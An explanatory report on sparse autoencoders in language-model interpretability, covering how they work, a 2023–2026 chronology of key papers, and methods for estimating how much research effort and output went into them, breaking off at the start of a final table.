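# How much research effort went into sparse autoencoders, 2023–2025

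## What are sparse autoencoders, and when did researchers take them up?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Researchers call each direction a feature and hope that it corresponds to one concept a person could name, such as legal language or the Golden Gate Bridge. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability research that tries to explain what a trained model computes by reverse-engineering its internal parts and how they interact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls SAEs a standard tool for extracting features but says they have systematic failures.

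### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A neuron is roughly one position in this list. The obvious way to find out what a layer does is to pick a neuron, collect the text on which its number is high, and label the neuron based on that text.

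This mostly fails in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. No sensible label covers all four. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Image models have them too, including a well-known one that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

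The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with *n*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in tiny networks trained to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important. At 80% sparsity, meaning that each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, since one concept's presence looks like the faint presence of its neighbours. Interference stays low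 when concepts are rare, because they seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition, but gave up. Even when they allowed only one neuron to fire at a time, single neurons stayed polysemantic, and they explain why with a small calculation. Suppose that one on/off neuron has to help predict the next token, and that four equally common inputs, A to D, each call for a different token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, because it predicts better. Researchers who wanted units that each represent one concept had to separate the concepts in a model that was already trained.

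### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts are directions and only a few are present at once, one can look for a set of directions that rebuilds every activation from just a few members of the set. This problem, sparse dictionary learning, is decades old. Neuroscientists applied it to natural images in the 1990s, and *Position* (2025) traces SAEs trained directly on images back to at least 2011. The new step was to aim the method at the inside of a language model. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use about the simplest version there is:

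$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$$

$$\hat{x} = M^{T}c$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert c\rVert_1$$

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activations *x* by a table of numbers *M*, which has one row per feature and more rows than *x* has entries. It then adds an offset *b*, and the function ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The result is the sparse code *c*, which has one number per feature, most of them zero. The second line is the decoder, which reconstructs the original activations by adding up the feature directions, each weighted by its number in *c*. Training reduces the loss in the third line, without anyone supplying a list of concepts. The loss is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, plus a sparsity penalty equal to the sum of the numbers in *c* multiplied by a constant *α*.

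A toy example shows what each piece does. A layer with two neurons has to store three concepts: Korean text, HTTP requests and academic citations. It stores them as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. The rows of *M* are these three directions, *b* is zero, and a concept has strength 2 whenever it is present.

| Text contains | Two neurons (*x*) | Sparse code (*c*) | Reconstruction |
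|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| HTTP request | (−1, 1.73) | (0, 2, 0) | (−1, 1.73) |
| Citation | (−1, −1.73) | (0, 0, 2) | (−1, −1.73) |
| Korean and HTTP request | (1, 1.73) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) |

The first neuron has the value −1 for both an HTTP request and a citation, so nobody could tell the two apart from that neuron alone. In the code, each position represents one concept.

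The penalty is needed because more than one code can reconstruct the same input perfectly. The code (3, 1, 1) rebuilds (2, 0) as well as (2, 0, 0) does, since equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. With *α* at 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 on (2, 0, 0) and 0.5 on (3, 1, 1), so training favours the code with a single concept. When two concepts coincide, as in the last row of the table, this encoder finds the right pair but gives each only half its strength. That makes the reconstruction less accurate, so the approach relies on concepts being rare.

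The penalty also makes every feature come out slightly too faint, an effect researchers call shrinkage. For Korean text alone, the loss is (2 − *c*)² + 0.1*c*, which is smallest when *c* is 1.95 rather than the true value of 2. Several variants of the SAE exist largely to remove this effect. Gated SAEs use separate calculations to detect a feature and estimate its strength. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and set anything below it to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest numbers in the code, a design called TopK.

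### Do real features look like concepts?

Researchers could interpret sparse autoencoder features often enough to be excited, but far from always. Cunningham and colleagues tested features from two small open models. They had a language model describe each feature from sample text, then use that description to predict where the feature would activate in other text. The features scored higher on average than neurons, random directions and older statistical decompositions, but individual scores were uneven. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The advantage also shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared by the last one.

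Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of activations from a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. The dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 features, including ones for DNA sequences and Hebrew text. A human rater who did not know which were features and which were neurons scored the features as far more interpretable, according to Anthropic's lay summary, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*.

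Researchers ran into bigger problems when they applied SAEs to larger models. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations in one layer with an SAE's reconstruction of them, the model's predictions became as bad as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget, so the reconstruction was missing something that GPT-4 uses. Many features also turn out to be dead, meaning that they almost never activate. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic found that about 65% of the 34 million features in their largest dictionary were dead. Gao and colleagues reduced the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features.

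Other failures are harder to fix. A feature for "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, which makes it hard to claim that any one SAE's dictionary is the definitive list of concepts in a model.

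Researchers working on SAEs also developed two related tools, the transcoder and the crosscoder. A transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so its features describe the layer's computation, not just the activations at one point. A crosscoder learns a single set of features shared across several layers or two models, which lets researchers follow a feature through a network or compare the two models.

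### The chronology

Researchers were already working on sparse autoencoders before autumn 2023. Cunningham and colleagues built on earlier work by Lee Sharkey and others, and Bricken and colleagues mention interim reports that followed the 2022 superposition paper. The dates below show when the method spread, when it ran into problems, and when work on it continued.

- In September 2023 Cunningham and colleagues, who worked at small organisations and in the MATS mentorship programme, posted the first of the two founding papers on language models.
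- On 4 October 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published the second.
- In April 2024 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, already at work on SAEs, gave its two main goals as scaling them to larger models and doing more basic science on them.
- On 21 May 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model then in use.
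- In June 2024 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI followed with 16 million features on GPT-4.
- In August 2024 Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released an open collection of SAEs for Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models.
- In January 2025 *AxBench* (2025) reported that even simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering, which means pushing a model's output towards a chosen concept.
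- The same month, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) cast doubt on the automated scores that researchers use to judge features.
- In February 2025 Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match SAEs at detecting properties of text from a model's activations, though they did not rule out that SAEs help elsewhere.
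- By April 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had published a negative result of their own, with the news that their team was deprioritising fundamental SAE research "for the moment".
- In June 2025 *Position* made the case for SAEs as a way to discover unknowns.
- In January 2026 *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) took up the question of what a feature does, working from a model's weights.
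- In March 2026 *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) built further on SAE features.
- In May 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, published a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*, in which SAEs came close to the benchmark's fine-tuning reference once a supervised procedure chose and labelled the features.

### Why the size of the effort matters

A list like this shows when the research happened but gives almost no indication of how much there was. These papers could be most of the research on SAEs or a small, well-known fraction of it.

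The difference matters because people make claims that depend on it. Barez and colleagues count the allocation of resources among the risks of mechanistic interpretability, and SAEs are a natural target for that worry because three of the largest AI companies took them up and a run of negative results followed. The claim that the field over-committed to SAEs and the claim that researchers gave up on them too early are both about quantities: how many people worked on SAEs, for how long, and out of what total. If forty people worked on SAEs full time for two years, they would be a tenth of the workforce in a field of four hundred, but half in a field of eighty.

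## What counts as work on sparse autoencoders, and who gets the credit?

Any estimate of how many people worked on sparse autoencoders depends on which work the estimator includes and how they credit shared work. Careful people can make these choices differently and get very different totals from the same research.

### Units of effort

Effort is an input, made up of the hours people spend and the computing power they use. Most of the available records are of outputs, such as papers and code, because timesheets are not public.

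| Unit | What one unit is | Input or output |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time equivalent (FTE) | One person working full time for the period counted | Input |
| Project | One place in a training programme, for a fixed number of weeks | Input, roughly |
| Compute | Processor time, or the number of calculations | Input |
| Author | One named person on a paper | Input, but without the hours |
| Paper | One posted or published piece of research | Output |
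| Code contribution | One change to a library, or one released set of SAEs | Output |

An FTE figure means little unless the period it covers is stated. Twelve weeks of full-time work is one FTE over those twelve weeks, 0.23 over a year and 0.08 over three years. Published estimates can also be very imprecise. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, part of an annual survey of research agendas, gave 1–10 FTEs for one agenda unrelated to SAEs. A commenter suggested 2, averaged over the year.

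The compute a project uses is a poor guide to how many people worked on it. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute on the Gemma Scope collection, which contains over 400 SAEs, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built a set of eight tests for SAEs and trained over 200 of their own to try it on, with only 500 million tokens each. Running the tests takes about 110 minutes per SAE on a single RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card, so 200 SAEs would take roughly 370 hours, or 15 days (own calculation, assuming every SAE takes as long as the size they timed). Yet *SAEBench* has fifteen authors, five more than Gemma Scope.

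Hours spent on SAEs are also not the same as hours taken away from something else. Gross effort is all the work people did on SAEs. Redirected effort is the part that would otherwise have gone to other interpretability research. If person *i* spends time *h* on SAEs, and would have spent a fraction *q* of it on other interpretability work, then:

$$\text{gross} = \sum_i h_i \qquad \text{redirected} = \sum_i q_i h_i$$

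Suppose two people each spend half a year on SAEs. Without SAEs, one would have studied language models by another method, and the other would have gone into robotics. Gross effort is one person-year, and redirected effort is the first person's half-year. The claim that the field over-committed to SAEs depends mainly on redirected effort, which is harder to estimate because *q* depends on what people would have done otherwise.

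### Which papers count?

The narrow count covers work whose subject is the training, evaluation, theory or failures of SAEs. The broad count adds work on transcoders and crosscoders, and work that uses any of the three as a main tool. Some papers are hard to classify under these definitions.

A paper that proposes a new kind of SAE is easy to classify. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the gated SAE, so it belongs in both counts.

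Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied why language models make up facts about some people and things but decline to answer about others. They searched ready-made SAEs from Gemma Scope for features that activate only on names the model can recall facts about, or only on names it can't. They found both kinds, and the features worked across basketball players, films, songs and cities. When they strengthened the feature for unknown names in a small Gemma model, it refused nearly every question in their test. We include this paper only in the broad count because it uses SAEs to study hallucination. It also found that features learned from the base model changed the behaviour of the chat version, which is a result about SAEs themselves. But that result is a by-product, and if we moved every paper with one into the narrow count, the two counts would differ little.

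*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a general benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, with two tracks, four tasks and five models. SAEs are one of five baseline methods in one track. *MIB* belongs in neither count. It does evaluate SAEs, and the narrow count covers evaluation, but including it on that basis would mean including any paper with a row for SAEs in its results table. If we instead divided the paper by topic, and assumed that both tracks took equal work and that each of the five methods did too, the SAE share would be ½ × ⅕, or a tenth of a paper, but those assumptions are too rough to justify such a precise figure.

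The hardest of these cases is a rival method. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, used semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. They collected a model's activations in a table *A*, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and looked for two smaller tables whose product approximates it:

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

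Each column of *Z* is a feature, and *Y* gives how strongly each feature contributes to each token. Like *Y*, an SAE's code has no negative weights, but the SAE's encoder can calculate those weights for any new text, whereas the factorisation solves directly for *Y* on the text being analysed. Shafran and colleagues report that their features work better than SAEs for steering and about as well for detecting concepts.

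Both counts exclude this paper because Shafran and colleagues present their method as a replacement for SAEs, although they trained some SAEs for comparison. Barez and colleagues also class the method as an alternative, one that is competitive in small evaluations but lacks systematic comparisons at large scale. The paper would clearly count if the question were how much effort went into finding features without labelled examples.

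All four papers mention SAEs in their title or abstract, so a keyword search would return all of them, but only two belong in the broad count and one in the narrow count. These papers are test cases for the definitions, so the ratio can't be generalised to other papers, but it shows that someone has to read the search results before counting them. Lists compiled by people need the same check. The *Sparse Coding* page in the 2025 edition of Shallow Review includes *SAEBench*, the hallucination paper and the matrix factorisation paper, but not *MIB*, so the page's FTE estimate matches neither count exactly.

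### Whole and fractional counting

Once a paper is in the count, someone has to get the credit for it. Whole counting, which the literature on measuring research usually calls full counting, gives every participant one full credit. Fractional counting divides a single credit between them. For an organisation *o*, let *a* be the number of authors it has on paper *p*, let *n* be the paper's total number of authors, and let *m* be the number of organisations involved. The paper then gives the organisation one of these credits:

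$$\text{whole: } 1 \text{ if } a_{po} > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

$$\text{fractional by author: } \frac{a_{po}}{n_p}$$

$$\text{fractional by organisation: } \frac{1}{m_p} \text{ if } a_{po} > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

An organisation's total is the sum of its credits over all papers. An author with two employers counts as half an author for each.

The two fractional versions can give very different results. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, describe a hypothetical paper with nine authors at one organisation and one at another. Counting by organisation gives each organisation 0.5. Counting by author gives them 0.9 and 0.1, which Waltman and van Eck consider the more reasonable guess when nothing else is known about who did the work. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature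 1970-2018* (2020) documents many other variants.

According to *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015), one can argue that whole counting measures participation and fractional counting measures contribution. Whole counting works for finding how many SAE papers involved someone at Anthropic. But adding up the whole counts for different organisations inflates the total, because a paper from five organisations is counted five times.

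Whole counting also favours fields with long author lists. Waltman and van Eck make this argument about citations, but it also applies to effort. The Shallow Review page lists 27 authors for *Circuit Tracing* and three for *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. Adding up authorships gives the first paper nine times the weight of the second, however many hours each took. If SAE papers have longer author lists than other interpretability papers, this method exaggerates their share of the field.

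### One project, four tallies

These choices affect how a single piece of work is counted. *SAEBench* can appear in tallies of papers, people and organisations, training-programme projects, and software.

The paper counts once in both the narrow and the broad count. It could be counted more than once by mistake, because it appears as a preprint, as a conference poster and a proceedings paper by Karvonen and colleagues, and on the website of MATS, the mentorship programme. Software that compares text could miss the duplicates, since the abstract on the MATS website mentions eight SAE architectures and the proceedings abstract mentions seven. Comparing titles can also fail, as the Shallow Review page lists the matrix factorisation paper under an earlier title.

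*SAEBench* adds fifteen authors to a tally of people under whole counting, and under fractional counting each gets 1/15 of a paper, about 0.07. Together they name five organisations, but four describe themselves as independent and another four give no affiliation. The table shows how the credit is divided (own calculation).

| Affiliation | Authors | Whole | Fractional by organisation | Fractional by author |
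|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode Research | 3 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| University College London | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Cambridge Consultants | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| MATS Research | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Independent | 4 | – | – | 0.27 |
| None given | 4 | – | – | 0.27 |
| **Total** | **15** | **5** | **1** | **1** |

Anthropic's credit is 1, 0.20 or 0.07, depending on the method. A fourth method, which credits only the first author's affiliation, would give all five organisations zero, because the first author, Adam Karvonen, is listed as independent.

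Counting by printed affiliation will probably give Google DeepMind too little credit. Four *SAEBench* authors list no affiliation, and two of them, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, are also authors of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection. Assigning both to Google DeepMind would raise its credit for *SAEBench* from zero to 2/15, or 0.13. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, another Gemma Scope author, also list no affiliation on the hallucination paper.

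*SAEBench* counts as one MATS output in a tally of training-programme projects, and Karvonen and colleagues say they did the work as part of the programme. The MATS page for the paper names three of the fifteen authors as alumni, so fractional counting by author would give MATS 3/15, or 0.20. Counting the paper as one whole project is right for measuring the share of MATS projects that were about SAEs. For the share of SAE research that came out of MATS, 0.20 is more defensible, though arguably too low if the programme brought the team together.

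*SAEBench* is also a public tool, with open code, downloadable SAEs and a results browser on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. A tally of software might count it as one tool or as more than 200 released SAEs. The contribution note lists five people who built and maintained the infrastructure, three of them from Decode Research. Dividing credit for the tool equally among those five gives Decode Research 0.60 of it, three times its share of the credit for the paper.

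Adding these tallies together would be a mistake because it would count the same project three times, as a paper, a programme output and a tool.

### Unpublished work

The most obvious error shared by every source is that they miss projects researchers never publish, which pushes totals down. Companies may keep results internal, and students may drop an idea after a month. Shallow Review uses only public information, and its *Methodology* says this leaves it "off by some additional unknown factor". The review tries to include early and hard-to-describe work, but says that it generally fails and mostly captures work that someone could already write a paper about. It does not estimate how much it misses.

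Author lists also leave out some people who worked on published papers. In the gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues thank Nicholas Sonnerat for work on their code and help with labelling features, but they do not list him as an author. A headcount based on that paper's author list would omit him, although he was an author of Gemma Scope four months later.

The effect on the SAE share of interpretability is less clear. If researchers abandon SAE projects about as often as other interpretability projects, the share stays the same even though both totals are too low. The disappointing results of early 2025 may have led people to drop SAE projects without publishing, but they also gave researchers a reason to publish negative results they might otherwise have withheld.

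### Part-time contributors

Counting every author as full-time inflates totals, probably by a lot. Karvonen and Can Rager led *SAEBench*, trained the SAEs, helped run the evaluations and wrote most of the first draft. Others implemented a single test, and one author contributed to project management. If, for illustration, the two leaders worked full time for six months and the other thirteen authors spent a tenth of their time on it over the same period, the total would be 1 + 0.65 = 1.65 person-years. Counting all fifteen as full-time would give 7.5, more than four times as much.

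Fractional counting makes credits add up to the number of papers, but it still does not measure effort. Papers take different amounts of time, and an equal split gives the project manager as much credit as the person who wrote most of the code.

Supervisors make the problem worse because one person can appear on many papers at once. Nanda is an author of 12 of the 43 outputs on the Shallow Review page (own count). Adding up author lists without removing repeated names would count him twelve times. Dividing each paper equally among its authors gives him about 2.6 papers, which is more sensible but doesn't show how many hours he spent on them. Removing repeated names corrects the headcount, but still counts someone who gave a project one afternoon a week the same as someone who worked on nothing else.

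### The delay before publication

Researchers publish work some time after they do it. Karvonen and colleagues were consulting sources for *SAEBench* by 20 January 2025, posted the preprint in March and presented the paper at a conference on 15 July. The conference date would place the project in the third quarter of 2025, although at least part of the work was done in the first quarter or earlier.

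Researchers can share work sooner in a forum post than in a paper, but this makes the work harder to date. Karvonen and colleagues cite posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, for three SAE variants, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and ProLU. A count limited to papers misses work published this way or dates it by a later paper.

The publication delay almost certainly lowers the total for 2023–2025. With a four-month delay, a count by publication date misses work from the last four months of 2025 and includes work from the last four months of 2022, when very few people were working on SAEs. The delay also makes changes of direction show up late. Papers that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already begun could still appear months after the team deprioritised fundamental SAE research.

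## How many papers appeared, and in which quarters?

Researchers probably published about a hundred papers and web posts on sparse autoencoders in language models between 2023 and 2025, most of them from late 2024 onwards. This is a rough estimate (own calculation, explained below). A short search found no published quarterly counts, and published totals cover different things. Output does not seem to have fallen in 2026, despite the negative results of early 2025.

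### Published counts

The best documented count comes from *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026), a survey that screened 194 separate records and kept 138 studies. That number is too high for 2023–2025 because it includes studies from well into 2026. It is also too low because the survey covers natural language processing (NLP), which deals with text and speech, and so mostly leaves out SAEs trained on image classifiers or protein models.

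Papers With Code 2, a site that sorts machine-learning papers by method, gives a total of 57 papers on its *Sparse Autoencoder* page. It places the method under computer vision with an introduction date of 2000, so the total includes work unrelated to language models. Even so, it is less than half of what Lamsiyah and colleagues found in language processing alone. The total is therefore not usable as either an upper or a lower bound on the number of SAE papers.

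*Why SAEs Suddenly Everywhere* (2026), a page of online study notes, informally counts "at least 10" SAE papers at NeurIPS 2025 and five or more at ICLR 2026, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. ICLR accepted 5,340 papers in 2026, according to Paper Copilot's *iclr 2026 statistics*, so five would be about one in a thousand, and even fifty would be under 1%. The notes present these counts as a sign that SAEs are in everything, but SAEs can be common throughout interpretability and still be a very small part of machine learning.

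### A series by quarter

Most machine-learning researchers post their papers on arXiv, a public repository, before or instead of publishing them in a journal or at a conference. Every arXiv identifier starts with the year and month of posting, so a paper whose identifier starts with 2309 was posted in September 2023. Anyone with a good bibliography can therefore use the identifiers to sort its papers into quarters.

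The June 2025 version of *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* cites 25 works on SAEs by their arXiv identifiers, and the second column of the table sorts them by quarter. The third column adds nine works that have no arXiv identifier in its bibliography or appeared too late to be included. All the figures use the broad count.

| Quarter | Cited with an arXiv identifier | Added from other sources | Minimum |
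|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2023 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Q4 2023 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q1 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q2 2024 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Q3 2024 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Q4 2024 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Q1 2025 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Q2 2025 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Q3 2025 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Q4 2025 | not covered | not covered | – |
| **Total** | **25** | **9** | **34** |

*(Own count.)*

These counts are minimums, and some are far too low. SAE research did not take off in October 2024 or stop in April 2025, even though the second column makes it look that way.

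The drop after March 2025 is the easier one to explain. The survey first appeared that month, and its June revision cites no later SAE paper by identifier, though researchers kept posting SAE papers. I added six from the middle of 2025. Two are from June. *Position* argued for SAEs as a tool of discovery, and the other paper used them to explain text classification. The other four are from the third quarter. In August, *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) made a case for training SAEs on text from a single domain. In September, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) adapted a model from research on scaling to study how SAEs improve as they grow, in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) also appeared in September, and the remaining paper from that quarter is on a binary variant of the autoencoder.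 These six are only the papers that a handful of other sources happened to mention, so the true number for those two quarters must be much higher.

The jump in late 2024 is partly real, but citation habits exaggerate it. Once a conference accepts a paper, later authors tend to cite the conference version, and the arXiv identifier drops out of the reference. The newest papers keep theirs because they have not been through a conference yet. Gao and colleagues posted their work on GPT-4 in June 2024, but the survey cites it as an ICLR 2025 paper, so it would be missing from the second quarter of 2024 if the third column did not add it back. A survey from March 2025 will therefore appear to cite fewer papers from early 2024 than it does.

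The Gemma Scope paper suggests that the survey's coverage of early 2024 is thin. In a workshop version from 15 November 2024, Lieberum and colleagues cite at least twelve pieces of SAE work dated 2024 (own count), most of which probably existed when the paper first came out in August. The survey's bibliography lists four from January to September. If twelve is closer to the true number, about three times as much work appeared in the first three quarters of 2024 as the second column suggests, and the steep rise at the end of the year started from a higher level.

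### How keyword searches go wrong

Counting the database results for "sparse autoencoder" instead of compiling a bibliography introduces two errors, one that raises the count and one that lowers it.

The search picks up unrelated work because the phrase "sparse autoencoder" is much older than the interpretability method. For example, the reference list of *Resurrecting the Salmon* contains a paper that uses a "stacked sparse autoencoder" to classify cancers from microRNA, a type of short genetic molecule. Other cases are less clear. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, ICML 2025) treats the SAE as a general tool for finding structure in data, including language-model activations and natural images, so there is a case for either including it or leaving it out.

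The search also misses relevant work that uses other words. The first 46 entries in the alphabetical reference list of Lamsiyah and colleagues are a convenient sample for checking how much it misses. Two of them fall outside both the narrow and the broad count: one is about circuits made of ordinary neurons, and the other is a general benchmark for steering models between languages, in which SAEs are one method among several. A search of titles for the exact phrase "sparse autoencoder" finds 32 of the remaining 44, or 73% (own count).

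The search missed these twelve papers because of how their titles are worded. One of the two founding papers, by Bricken and colleagues, has "dictionary learning" in its title, and the main paper on transcoders uses "transcoders". One title has a hyphen in "auto-encoders", another uses only the abbreviation SAE, and several give a finding without naming any method. Searching abstracts would recover many of these papers, but it would also bring in papers that only mention SAEs, such as the *MIB* benchmark.

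The title search finds 17 of the 20 works whose subject is the SAE itself (85%), but 15 of the 24 that use SAEs or their relatives for something else (63%). A count from a title search therefore overstates the share of SAE research that is about SAEs themselves.

Someone who knows both error rates can correct for them. If a search returns *K* papers, a fraction *p* of them are relevant, and the search finds a fraction *r* of all relevant papers, then the true number is:

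$$N = \frac{K \times p}{r}$$

Suppose a title search returns 100 papers. If *r* is 0.73 and nine in ten results are relevant, the true number is 100 × 0.9 / 0.73, or about 123. Lamsiyah and colleagues kept only 71% of the records they screened, and using that value for *p* gives about 97. The missed papers and irrelevant results might therefore nearly cancel out in the count, but only by luck, and the 97 relevant papers would not all be among the 100 search results.

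The 73% is uncertain. With 44 works, sampling error alone gives a range of about 58% to 84%. The figure is also more likely to be too high than too low, because the survey's search for SAE papers was presumably by name, and papers that never use the name were less likely to be included in its reference list.

### Posts outside the paper databases

A keyword search finds only papers that are in the database. Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research on its own site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, including the papers by Bricken and colleagues and by Templeton and colleagues. Independent researchers often post on the Alignment Forum or on LessWrong, a discussion site linked to it.

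*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* cites 25 works with arXiv identifiers and eight SAE references that are forum or *Transformer Circuits* posts (own count). The posts are 24% of these 33 references, which is too much work to ignore. The survey also cites other papers by conference, and including them would lower the share somewhat. Reference lists are the only evidence here, because no overall count of SAE forum posts turned up. They favour well-known posts and seldom include those with few comments and modest results.

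Including forum posts also makes double counting more likely, because many posts later become papers. BatchTopK, an SAE variant that shares a budget of active features across a batch of inputs, began as an Alignment Forum post, then became a NeurIPS 2024 workshop poster and, in December 2024, an arXiv paper. Gemma Scope's arXiv version belongs to the third quarter of 2024 and its workshop version to the fourth, so counting both would record one release twice and make output appear to rise.

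### Conferences and workshops

Conference listings would be the best source for a trend if someone had gone through them consistently, because each paper has passed review and appears once per venue. The closest available source is Alice Rigg's spreadsheet of ICLR 2025 submissions. Rigg searched for ten keywords, including "mechanistic", "feature", "sparse" and "sae", and skimmed about 4,000 titles. ICLR had 11,672 submissions that year. The spreadsheet was a reading list for people interested in interpretability, and it has no total for SAEs.

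The same 46 references include three SAE papers from ICLR 2025 and six from ICLR 2026, as well as two from ACL 2025 and seven from ACL 2026 (own count). ACL is the main conference on language processing, and three of its seven 2026 papers have titles that don't suggest they involve SAEs. The conferences also grew. According to Paper Copilot, ICLR accepted 3,703 papers in 2025 and 5,340 in 2026, an increase of 44%, so a doubling of SAE papers would mean a larger share of the conference. But with only three and six papers, one or two more or fewer acceptances would change this result.

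These numbers are also far below the real totals because the 46 references are only about a third of what the survey covers. That part of the list includes six ICLR 2026 papers, already more than the minimum of five given in *Why SAEs Suddenly Everywhere*.

Workshops matter more for SAEs than for most topics because small teams often present there first. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, had at least two SAE papers in 2024: Gemma Scope and a method for training SAEs faster by reusing one layer's dictionary for the next. In 2025 it had at least one, a benchmark of how interpretable SAE features are. *ClasSAE* (2026) cites an SAE paper from a 2026 ICLR workshop. A full count by workshop would require reading every programme.

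### Did output fall in 2026?

If the negative results of early 2025 had ended interest in SAEs, the number of papers should have dropped by 2026, even allowing for the delay before publication. A reasonable way to check is to count the works that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss in the main text of their survey. There are 107, excluding three other surveys and one forerunner from 2018. The second column of the table uses the years in the survey's citations.

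Some of those years are too late because the survey dates papers by their latest publication. It lists Cunningham et al., posted in September 2023, under 2024 and Gao et al. under 2025. The January 2025 paper that questioned automated scores for features is under 2026. ICLR causes much of this delay because it takes submissions the year before it meets. Paper Copilot, for example, had figures for ICLR 2026 submissions by 11 November 2025. The third column therefore moves ICLR papers back one year. This assumes that ICLR's share of each year's works is the same as in the 46 references (3 of 16 for 2025 and 6 of 24 for 2026).

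| Year | Works discussed, by the survey's dates | After moving ICLR papers back a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 2 |
| 2024 | 17 | 24 |
| 2025 | 41 | 45 |
| 2026, to early October | 48 | 36 |

*(Own count and calculation.)*

By the survey's dates, output kept rising. After the correction, it was roughly flat, with 36 works in about nine months of 2026, a rate of 48 a year, against 45 in 2025. The correction is incomplete because papers at other conferences also have earlier preprints, and completing it would lower the 2026 figure further. However, the survey is also most likely to miss the newest work. A collapse in output would still be hard to miss in these figures. At least seven of the 46 references are SAE preprints that first appeared between April and September 2026, long after the bad news.

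The estimate at the start of this section also comes from the table. Of the 107 works, 59 date from 2023 to 2025 before the correction and 71 after it. If all 138 studies in the survey have the same mix of dates, between 76 and 92 are from those years. Adding web posts at the earlier survey's rate of eight for every 25 papers gives a total of about 100 to 120. This overcounts a little, because Lamsiyah and colleagues already include some posts. But it leaves out papers on SAEs for images and biology, and every paper the survey missed, so the true total is more likely to be above this range than below it.

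The kind of work changed more clearly in 2026. The next table gives the narrow and broad counts for the same 44 references. The counts are based mostly on titles, and a stricter reader might classify two or three papers differently.

| Year in the survey | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 1 |
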